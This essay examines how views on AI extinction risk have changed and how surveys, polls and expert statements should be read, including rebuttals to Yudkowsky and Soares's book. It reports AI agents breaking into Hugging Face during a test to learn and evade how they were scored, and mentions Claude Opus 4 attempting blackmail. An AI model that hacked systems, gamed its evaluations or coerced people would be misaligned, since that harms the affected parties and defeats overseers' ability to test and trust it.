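[(200 × 25%) + (1,800 × 8%)] ÷ 2,000 = 9.7%.

A newspaper could report that concern had collapsed from 25% to 9.7%, although nobody had become less concerned. More generally,

change in average = (early students' share × change in their average) + (newcomers' share × [newcomers' average − old average]).

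In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 0.9 × (8 − 25), or −15.3 points. The second term can easily outweigh the first. If the early students had become more worried, averaging 35%, the overall average would still have fallen, to 10.7%.

It isn't clear which average is the better guide to the risk. The 200 know more, but they selected themselves by engaging with the subject, while most of the 1,800 may have read only one news story.

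Differences between the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys may partly reflect a change in who answered. In late spring 2026 the institute asked people to estimate the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr, a Greek business site that carried a Bloomberg article on the survey. The table compares the median answers with those from the institute's 2022 tournament.

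| Group and deadline | 2022 tournament | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, by 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 12% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |

AI experts on the institute's present panel seem less than half as worried as those of 2022, while AI Impacts' median for AI researchers was rising. The difference in who took part could explain the whole fall. The 2022 experts were about 30 people who had volunteered for months of argument about extinction, whereas the institute recruits its present panel for prominence in their fields. Some experts may also have become less worried, which the institute could check by comparing the answers of anyone who took part both times.

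### The early community

For a long time, few people had an opinion on AI existential risk. In late 2022, a longtime participant in an online forum for effective altruists recalled that around 2002 only Yudkowsky and a handful of others had recognised a problem. About five years later, readers of two websites were donating part of their salaries to keep MIRI going. In around 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who later directed large grants to AI safety, was still arguing that the problem was not a big one. His earlier objections are on record, which shows that he changed his mind. The community's growth is harder to interpret, because the community also recruited new members.

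In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues call the people who work on AI safety an *epistemic community*, meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers that other members have posted. Most of the people who advise such a student, and later judge the student's work, already belong to the community. Money also helped the community grow, including from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who funded many of its organisations and projects in 2022 until his exchange went bankrupt.

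This is a convincing account of how someone becomes an expert on AI risk, but it is a weak argument against what the experts believe. Doctors also train and examine their successors, although outsiders can check doctors' results. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study the rival AI ethics community in depth, so they can't show whether it certifies its experts differently.

Ahmed has since been blunter about the AI safety community. The notes to the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describe a community that keeps itself going by renewing its own sense of urgency, and trace much of that urgency to American fear that China will build AGI first. But people would sound just as urgent if the danger were real and close, so their tone does not help an outsider judge whether it is.

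Opinion among AI safety researchers depends as much on who leaves the field as on who joins it. One person who took a well-known introductory course on AI safety recalled that the group finished with more questions than answers, and that some members sought jobs or grants in the field anyway. This person then studied machine learning and decided that the course material did not hold up. A later survey of AI safety researchers might include those classmates but miss this person. *Big Picture AI Safety* acknowledges this problem, warning that everyone interviewed was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

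### Hinton, Bengio and the statement of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who had never heard of alignment were soon using a capable language model. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the most prominent researchers to change their minds in the months that followed.

Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he had expected AI to surpass people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer did. One reason was that GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. He thought its learning method might be better than the brain's. Another reason was that copies of a digital model can share everything each one learns, which people cannot do. In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him too. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but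 now thought it could arrive within a few years or decades.

Both men's reasons were largely about the speed of AI progress. The argument that a capable system would resist being switched off was no stronger in 2023 than in 2013, but it had felt less urgent when such systems seemed a lifetime away. This fits the finding that sceptical forecasters become more worried when they assume an early date for artificial general intelligence.

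Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's changes of mind are good evidence that the new systems were surprising, but weaker evidence about extinction risk, because journalists wrote about the people who had switched. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them and could see the same systems, did not change his mind. Hinton and Bengio had known each other for decades, so their judgements weren't fully independent. Hinton left Google in spring 2023 and said he wanted to talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, so the public learned of his new opinion just as he became freer to state it.

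On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it at first, including Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind also signed, according to NDTV. LeCun did not sign.

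The center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to make this easier. The statement was therefore partly an attempt to get more people to speak. Russell had been warning about the danger for years, so signing didn't mean he had changed his mind. The signers also didn't have to agree on how likely the danger was, since someone who puts the risk at 1% could easily think it deserves the same priority as a pandemic.

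### The attack, the resignation and the letter

According to Insider.gr, people who expected an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before July 2026, because attention had moved to AI's effects on the economy. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon reported similar incidents. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the attack. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to get around it.

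People who had doubted that AI systems would get around the limits set for them now had good reason to worry more, but those who already expected this, or whose main doubt was whether an AI could kill everyone, had less reason to.

The news in September was mostly testimony. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger then published his estimate of the risk, which was more than 10%. Hubinger had been concerned for years. He had previously worked at MIRI, and in 2019 he co-wrote a paper on how training might produce systems that deceive their trainers. The September news brought his concern to more people, who could easily have assumed that recent events had caused it.

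Employees of the AI companies also published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, describes it in his newsletter as a request for the US government to help them pace AI progress. He counts about 1,337 employees behind it, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. That is a lot of people to say this in public, but a list of signatures leaves out everyone who read the statement and disagreed. The signers may also have had different reasons, such as fear of extinction, worry about cyberattacks, or a belief that competitors are cutting corners.

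Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, recorded video interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI laboratories and has published 12 of them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invites viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

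Palisade says its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. The only interviewee from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who now runs Palisade. The interviews help explain why particular insiders are worried and why some of them stay in their jobs, but they can't show how common such worry is at the companies. Most of the interviewees may also have formed their opinions long before the recordings.

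### What the public told pollsters

Public polls avoid some of these problems because pollsters try to represent the whole public, but different polls seldom ask the same question. The Argument, an American political magazine, polled voters just before the July attack. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the research firm Public First ran for Politico a few days after Coxon resigned. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed two weeks later. The table also includes an earlier YouGov poll (2025).

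| Poll | Date | Who answered | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race | 43% |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Human extinction from AI is likely | About 25% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
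| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the difference between the figures in the last column comes from the wording, so they don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled over the summer. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That 63% consists of 17% who thought it would almost certainly happen, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. People who consider extinction "likely" would probably choose one of the top two answers. The Argument's figure of about 25% falls between the 17% in the top answer and the 37% in the top two, so the two polls are compatible with no change.

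Quinnipiac's 73% is higher still, but a person can be concerned that something *could potentially* happen while thinking it very unlikely. Wording can also lower the figure. When YouGov gave people in several Western countries a list of possible causes of human extinction, only 9% to 16% put AI or robots in their top three, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war. In another YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is no higher than the 43% for AI alone a year or so earlier, even though "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons. Many people seem to be expressing a general mood, much like the AI researchers who gave loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI by any route.

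Asking the same question each time avoids differences caused by changes in wording. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked samples of about 300 Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who named AI, robots or computers without prompting was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the latest survey, in 2026.

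Because the samples are small, the latest rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The observatory suggests that the summer's incidents and faster AI progress may have caused it. The figures also rose between 2024 and 2025, when people predicting catastrophe were supposedly losing the argument, so awareness can grow without much help from news coverage. But the question measures only whether AI comes to mind, so someone who lists it third may still think extinction is almost impossible.

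Broader opinions of AI moved much less in 2026. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change that could easily be chance. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, so opinion did not stay steady simply because people missed the news.

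Political identity may matter more than the incidents. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives could read about the same attack as liberals, so new evidence alone does not explain why only liberals became more worried. By 2026 Bernie Sanders had also proposed a ban on superintelligence and Donald Trump had rejected the idea, and some people probably followed politicians they trust. Who is in each group may also have changed, since people can start or stop calling themselves liberal.

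The size of the political gap also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 17% of 2024 voters on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in the same month that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

### Forming an opinion for the first time

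A representative poll of adults covers roughly the same population each time, but people in it who had no opinion can form one. Suppose that out of 100 adults, 20 are worried about extinction, 20 are not, and 60 have never thought about it. After a month of headlines, 24 of those 60 are worried and 36 are not. The worried share has risen from 20% to 44% of all adults, but fallen from 50% to 44% of adults with an opinion. A pollster could truthfully report a rise or a fall, even though nobody who already had an opinion has changed it.

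This could explain some of the rise in the observatory's figures. Ordinary polls rarely show whether a worried respondent was previously unconcerned or had never considered the question. Asking afterwards isn't reliable, because people misremember what they used to think.

### Asking the same people twice

Surveying the same people again is the best way to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people now hold opinions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does this for more general opinions about AI. It reports surveys of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people answering both.

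Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. It rose by 12.5 points among people who answered twice, so a change in who answered cannot explain the increase. The estimate for this group is also more precise, because comparing each person's two answers cancels out differences between people. Two separate samples would need nearly twice as many people to be as precise.

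The share of people expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States hardly changed, either overall or among those who answered twice, but it rose from 46% to 54% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month. These non-users had grown from 16% to 21% of adults, so some of them had probably used AI, disliked it and stopped. That would make non-users more negative as a group even if nobody's opinion had changed. Annenberg could look for this effect by following the people who were non-users both times. The rise could also be chance, because the groups were small.

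The Annenberg survey did not ask about extinction, and it ended on 19 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. A third round with the same people could show how many have changed their minds since, but a new question about extinction would have no earlier answers for comparison. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 members of its standing panel about AI on 22–28 June, just before the attack, and could ask them the same questions again. Our World in Data notes that most surveys of opinion on AI capture a single moment and that long-running comparable data are rare.

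Surveying the same people repeatedly can make them less typical of the public, because someone who answers questions about AI in March may notice more stories about it in April. Pollsters can estimate this effect by asking a fresh sample the same questions at the same time.

A survey could show whether new evidence had changed minds only if it also recorded which step of the argument people doubted. If the Hugging Face attack persuaded people as evidence, those who had doubted that AI systems would get past their limits should have changed their views most. If people with unrelated doubts changed their views just as much, the coverage or other people's alarm probably had more influence than the evidence. The date of the answers matters too, because events in 2026 can't explain the higher estimates that researchers gave AI Impacts in December 2024.

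It is hardest to detect when people have become more willing to speak at the AI companies, where employees have jobs and friendships to protect. An independent group could survey staff anonymously every few months and compare their answers with what they say publicly. If their private estimates of the risk stayed the same while public warnings multiplied, staff would have become more open without becoming more worried. Once chief executives call for a slower pace, as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman did in September, an employee who agrees has less to lose by saying so.

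Employees who don't trust a promise of anonymity could take part in a *list experiment*. Half of them, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The others do the same with a fifth statement added, that AI is at least 10% likely to kill everyone. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% agree with the fifth, and no individual has revealed an opinion. Researchers would need hundreds of respondents for a useful estimate, which the large companies could supply if they allowed the survey.

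## How each side calls the other uninformed

Polls can measure how opinion about AI has moved, but not which side understands the subject better. Many people in the dispute think they already know. They explain the disagreement by saying that their opponents haven't read the arguments, work in the wrong field, have a motive for believing what they do, or have made a specific mistake. Both sides make all of these charges, mostly in talks, essays and forum threads. The people who produce these care more about the dispute than the average researcher does, so the sources are better evidence of how the charges work than of how common they are.

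### Not having read the arguments

In an early exchange on LessWrong, a defender of Yudkowsky's Sequences asked whether a critic of the case for AI risk had read them all. The Sequences are a collection of hundreds of posts on reasoning and AI. The critic said reading them would take half a year, and asked whether people without that much time had to stay out of the discussion.

The defender said that a theologian who tells atheists to read every Christian writer since Augustine is being unfair, but that a neurosurgeon can reasonably ignore advice on technique from someone who has never studied medicine. The defender was unsure which case the dispute over AI resembled. But the defender had once held much the same views as the critic and had changed them after reading the Sequences, and so thought the simplest explanation was that the critic was making the same mistakes.

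The critic then asked which posts had changed the defender's mind, and admitted to having read about 30. This astonished another participant, because the critic had argued about the subject on the site so often. The defender looked through the list and was surprised to find no post that seemed likely to have changed their mind directly. Perhaps the Sequences had improved the defender's reasoning in general, or perhaps learning that a very intelligent person believed in the danger had helped. If the second explanation was right, the defender was trusting an expert, and the critic had no argument to assess.

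The biologist PZ Myers named this kind of demand the *courtier's reply* in 2006. He was answering people who said Richard Dawkins knew too little theology to criticise religion. Myers compared them to a courtier who hears that the emperor is naked and complains that the speaker has not studied the literature on imperial clothing. The reply is a fallacy if the courtier never shows how that literature answers the objection.

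The best answer to Myers is that some objections do come from ignorance, which can take a long time to correct. The defender thought a convincing reply would have to be as long as Yudkowsky's own writing, just as neurosurgery textbooks have to be long. But outsiders can check neurosurgeons' results before reading a textbook, and the Sequences have no comparable results to check.

Another participant, who maintained a software project's documentation, had stopped telling people to read the whole manual and instead sent them a link to the page that dealt with their problem. Someone who knows the AI risk literature well should usually be able to do the same.

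A further participant pointed out that nobody can consistently expect new evidence to push their beliefs in a particular direction. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after reading, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a critic puts the risk at 10% and sees a 20% chance that the Sequences would give good reasons to raise it to 40%. If *x* is the estimate the critic would hold otherwise, then

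10% = (0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × *x*),

which makes *x* 2.5%. The critic should therefore expect that reading would probably lower the estimate a little. If a defender insists that everyone who reads the Sequences becomes worried, the critic can either count that as evidence now, without reading them, or suspect that the Sequences would persuade people whether or not they were right.

Not everyone who read the Sequences became as worried as Yudkowsky. The critic cited a survey of the site's users in which 38.5% had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome existential risk, so at least 22% had read most of the Sequences and chosen a different risk. But as another participant replied, a person can rank AI second and still think it very dangerous.

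People worried about AI risk have a stronger case that a critic is uninformed when they can point to something the critic said. In a later discussion, one commenter called the psychologist Steven Pinker and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson intelligent, but thought they had clearly not engaged with the core arguments. The commenter paraphrased them as saying things like "just unplug it" and "why would it be evil?". The question about evil does suggest a misunderstanding, because the argument doesn't require malice. "Just unplug it" is weaker evidence, because someone who says it may not know the standard reply, that a capable system would try to prevent this, or may know the reply and think it wrong.

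The same commenter named the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Will MacAskill as people who had thought seriously about the arguments and still disagreed with Yudkowsky. So even if someone corrected Pinker and Tyson, informed people would still disagree.

### Working in the wrong field

The LessWrong critic had also written to more than 400 AI researchers and computer scientists about the risk. By the critic's account, many replied that such fears came from a lack of knowledge, and told the critic to come back after learning enough to ask intelligent questions. The defender gave the same kind of answer, but about knowledge of the Sequences rather than computer science. The critic complained that nobody learns anything this way, because each side thinks it is obviously right and the others are idiots.

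Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made a more detailed version of the charge in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", published on Idle Words. He compares AI risk to string theory, which is interesting to think about but can't be tested by experiment. He says real progress in AI comes from feeding huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. He thinks the idea of recursive self-improvement rests on a misunderstanding of how AI works, because a trained network has no part that it could keep adjusting to make itself smarter.

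This is more useful than telling people to study computer science, because it identifies the mistake they are supposed to have made. Some parts of it have held up better than others. Some programs now improve parts of their own software and training, though nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. Cegłowski also jokes that Stephen Hawking, for all his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The comparison works only if an AI starts out confined to a server and can get what it wants only by talking to people. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can also break into other computers.

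One of his arguments seems to help the other side. He says that programmers can't build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of giving a self-improving machine flawless values on the first attempt. That is a good reason to doubt the proposed solution, but it should also make anyone who thinks the machine is possible more afraid of it.

Cegłowski isn't an AI researcher, so a rule that counted only AI researchers as experts would exclude both him and Yudkowsky. He more or less accepts this, since he compares everyone's present understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. The alchemists were careful and got a lot right, but they lacked the instruments to make the discoveries that mattered. If he is right, the field that could answer the question does not exist yet.

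Worried people make the opposite charge, that specialists in today's systems know too little about other kinds of AI. In the comments on the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, one reader complained about people who think superintelligence must be impossible if large language models can't reach it. The reader thought Yudkowsky had been around long enough to know that researchers would look for another approach. Another reader, a safety researcher, agreed with Newport that language models are not on the path to superintelligence, but strongly disagreed that this was a reason to stop talking about it. Both readers have a point, but someone who has seen several approaches come and go doesn't necessarily understand the one that will work.

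In 2026, participants in an online argument disagreed about what Yudkowsky's expertise would be worth to an AI company. One claimed that his experience, like Soares's, would be worth more than $1 million a year, while another thought he lacked the skills for an entry-level research job. Whether he could get such a job has some bearing on how well he can judge how training shapes a system's goals, which is one of the main steps in his argument, but little on how well he can judge how governments would respond to a dangerous AI.

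### Having a motive

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. One reader commented under the essay that their arguments were reasonable but hard to read in good faith, because their business depended on speeding AI up. Another replied that MIRI had the same problem. By this reader's account, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and its donations would probably dry up if the two men announced that the risk was extremely low.

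Both men who answered the charge pointed to their histories. Matthew Barnett said that, starting in 2023, he had written hundreds of sceptical posts and messages about AI risk before he had any plan to start an AI company. He also thought friends and colleagues influence people's opinions far more than money does. Yudkowsky said a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001, when the organisation was aiming to build powerful AI quickly, he had decided that making AI safe might need separate work. In the early 2020s he had concluded that technical work would not succeed in time, and MIRI had turned mostly to warning the world.

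These histories make it less likely that either man is lying, but as another participant pointed out, motivated reasoning is largely self-deception. Barnett held his opinions before he had a company, but the company gives him a new reason not to reconsider them. Yudkowsky became more alarmed both times he changed his mind, so those changes don't show that he would find it easy to announce good news.

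A person's motives matter most when an outsider has to take their word. If the outsider can check a claim about how developers train AI, they don't need to know who pays the person making it, though a motive is still a reason to look for what that person left out. One participant complained that readers had posted only one comment on the essay's substance and many on money. A moderator eventually suggested that people spend more time on the arguments.

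Cegłowski accuses believers of a different motive, religion. He calls the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0" because believers imagine building a god, feel they must act immediately and need money. He counts four ways the belief offers immortality. He also distinguishes judging the arguments (the *inside view*) from judging the people who make them (the *outside view*). For example, he thinks that if visitors in robes and beads argue brilliantly that a UFO is on its way, their listener should still conclude that they belong to a cult.

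The outside view would dismiss a true warning as quickly as a false one, as would a policy of never acting on clever arguments. A LessWrong user objected that Cegłowski was attacking the supposed source of a belief and not the belief itself, and asked whether he would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a reply. The user also argued that Cegłowski's opening example counts against him. In 1945, physicists wondered whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and they settled the question by calculation, not by asking what sort of person would worry about it. But they could do this only because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, and nobody has an equally good theory of AI.

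The comparison with religion is still popular. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk for new readers in June. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI in a long line of expected technological catastrophes that never happened, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and must be evaluated separately. The failures are a good reason to start with a low estimate, although the list could never have included a correct prediction of extinction, since nobody would have survived to add it. This limitation doesn't apply to predictions of mass famine, which many people would have survived.

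### Why good rebuttals are scarce

People who worry about AI risk often notice that their critics argue badly. titotal (2024) is sceptical of the risk but agrees in *Motivation gaps* that much of the criticism is hostile or lazy, and explains why this would happen whether or not the critics were right.

People who think everyone could soon die have a strong reason to write articles, raise money and prepare an answer to every objection, but people who find the danger unconvincing have a reason to spend their time on something else. titotal calls this difference a *motivation gap*. By titotal's estimate, AI safety had about half a billion dollars in funding and hundreds of full-time staff in 2024, while almost no organisation existed to argue that the risk was small.

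titotal imagines a school-leaver called Emily, who finds polished arguments for AI risk and then searches for the other side. She finds mockery, political insults and articles that never address the argument. When she takes the best objections back to her worried friends, they have an expert's answer to each, so she concludes that the danger is real. titotal compares her to a man who becomes a Christian because missionaries come to his door and atheists never do.

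People who write criticism usually need another motive, such as anger, politics, money or amusement. titotal admits to being annoyed by some prominent effective altruists, and to enjoying claims like the one that a superintelligence could derive general relativity from a blade of grass. Selection by engagement affects who keeps reading, and the motivation gap then affects which of the people who stopped explain why.

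A lack of good rebuttals is therefore weak evidence for an argument. Suppose an outsider thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If a flawed argument would attract a thorough rebuttal 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, finding no rebuttal should raise the outsider's confidence in the argument to 90%. If few critics take the time to respond, and the figures are instead 20% and 10%, the outsider's confidence should rise only to 53%.

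The motivation gap does not show that the less motivated side is right. titotal notes that the people most worried about the ozone layer were correct, and that climate science was also correct, even though oil companies paid for plenty of polished criticism of it. One commenter doubted that money would turn hostile critics into careful ones, because much of the early work on AI risk lost its authors money and damaged their reputations. Another replied that careful work needs motivation as well as a love of truth, so most of titotal's explanation still holds. Some motivated critics may also choose mockery because it works. An opponent of AI regulation can reach far more voters with a joke about effective altruists buying a castle than with a long rebuttal.

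The gap may be shrinking. In April 2024, titotal expected companies to start funding sceptics if regulation threatened their profits. Mechanize's founders published their long rebuttal 19 months later, and Barnett describes himself as one of very few people who have engaged deeply with the arguments for AI risk and still work to speed up AI. If more such people appear, outsiders will be able to learn more from the quality of the criticism.

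titotal suggests asking how strong the sceptics' case would be if they too had a hundred full-time advocates. This is hard to do, since nobody can weigh arguments that nobody has thought of. It is more practical to pay neutral people to study the question, as the Forecasting Research Institute did, and to answer careful critics when they appear. titotal says effective altruists responded at length to a hostile magazine article about their movement, while a peer-reviewed argument by the philosopher David Thorstad against an intelligence explosion received only a few comments. Critics who notice this will learn to be hostile.

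### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The quarrel about salaries distracted people from the essay's specific charges. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AIs preferences very different from human ones. According to Barnett and colleagues, the book chapter that makes this case contains a fictional conversation of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink, but effectively no empirical research. The book's online appendix lists real incidents, though, such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that these incidents are poor evidence of alien drives, because people also blackmail each other and admire Hitler.

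They also call the theory unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The comparison leaves out an important difference. People know from long experience that hardly any co-workers are poisoners, but nobody knows how often a trained system has the goals it seems to have. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that friendly behaviour can't support a theory that would explain hostile behaviour just as well.

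People on LessWrong have argued about whether this complaint is fair. One user thought a theory could be unfalsifiable only in comparison with a rival. If a pessimist and an optimist both expect AI agents to become more capable, and disagree only about the final outcome, nothing that happens before then can favour either view. Another user answered that a theory predicting a green sky and one predicting any colour except green can both be proved wrong, while a theory that allows every colour can't be. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the complaint by saying what they expect *not* to see in the next few years.

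Yudkowsky's admirers credit him with predicting that AIs would exploit flaws in the goals people give them. A participant in the discussion of the essay pointed out that researchers had seen this happen before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned rewards for moving towards a target and lost nothing for moving away, so it rode in circles. This charge is fair, because anyone can check the date. Yudkowsky was not the first to notice the problem, but that doesn't count against his argument.

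The most technical charge concerns the book's comparison of AI training to natural selection, which gave people tastes nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Developers train AIs by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain, while gradient descent can adjust every number in the network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. For example, someone who grows up in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

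A reader replied that gradient descent makes all of these adjustments by a simple rule, aimed at a simple measure of error, and that such a rule would easily fit into DNA. So developers can change every part of a network without controlling what each part does. This is a good answer to the essay, but it doesn't show that the book is right. If neither comparison is close enough to rely on, finding out whether AIs will have the goals their developers want requires evidence from AIs.

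Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's claim that people will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. They say Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and that AIs will pass through a similar stage in which people can find and fix problems. They cite how much better language models became at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. A LessWrong user agreed that people are getting better at aligning weak systems but argued that there is still only one critical try, because however slowly AI improves, some system will be the first that could defeat everyone if it tried. The underlying disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply to that one.

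Other readers complained that the essay had answered the book but ignored the best version of the argument. One said that AIs don't need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could also be a disaster. A defender of the essay replied that this was a different argument from Yudkowsky and Soares's, and asked where to find the better version of theirs. The first reader admitted not knowing the field well enough to say. In the exchange over the Sequences, too, nobody could point to the better material that the critic had supposedly missed.

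The complaint is still partly right. Barnett and colleagues chose the book because they thought it came closer than anything else to a standard case for doom. If they have refuted it, people who relied on its argument should be less worried. But Paul Christiano expects things to go wrong in a different way, so refuting the book would give him little reason to change his mind.

A separate quarrel began when a blogger read the book and found its evidence unconvincing. A defender of the book said that weak evidence for an idea is no reason to disbelieve it. An opponent answered that if experts devote a whole book to the best case for an idea and it doesn't convince, that counts against the idea. The defender replied that this is true only if a correct idea would probably have come with compelling evidence, and that the book was arguably not meant to convince readers of the claim in its title.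 The opponent asked why it had that title. The defender answered that it was a short introduction for the public, and that a non-expert who read it and became as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake.

The defender wanted to see the opponent's view as a calculation. Suppose a reader puts the danger at 10% before opening the book. The table shows what the reader's estimate should be after finding the book unconvincing, under two assumptions about what kind of book it is.

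| Kind of book | Chance it convinces if the danger is real | Chance it convinces if not | Estimate after an unconvincing book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short introduction | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| Best available evidence | 80% | 10% | 2% |

Someone who has read only the book can therefore fairly call its evidence weak, and should become less worried, by an amount that depends on how much evidence such a book would contain if the danger were real. Supporters can defend their conclusion against disappointed readers by calling the book a short introduction, but then they can't treat the readers it convinced as well informed.

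### A joint article by two opposing groups

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicted gradual change like the change that followed electricity. Each group could easily have accused the other of not understanding the subject.

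The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes several specific charges that the other side is uninformed. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI spreads slowly where mistakes can do serious harm, citing hospital software for predicting sepsis. The AI Futures Project answered that such software was outdated technology from the 2010s, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. An outsider can look up both claims. They are also compatible, since a doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still chooses the treatment.

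The same rebuttal answers the objection, which Cegłowski shares, that intelligence is too vague for anyone to say a machine could have more of it than people do. Size is vague too. Nobody can say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is certainly larger than both.

In November 2025, the two groups jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists 11 points of agreement. The article grew out of a workshop that July, where members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both groups agree that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give current AIs autonomous control over critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

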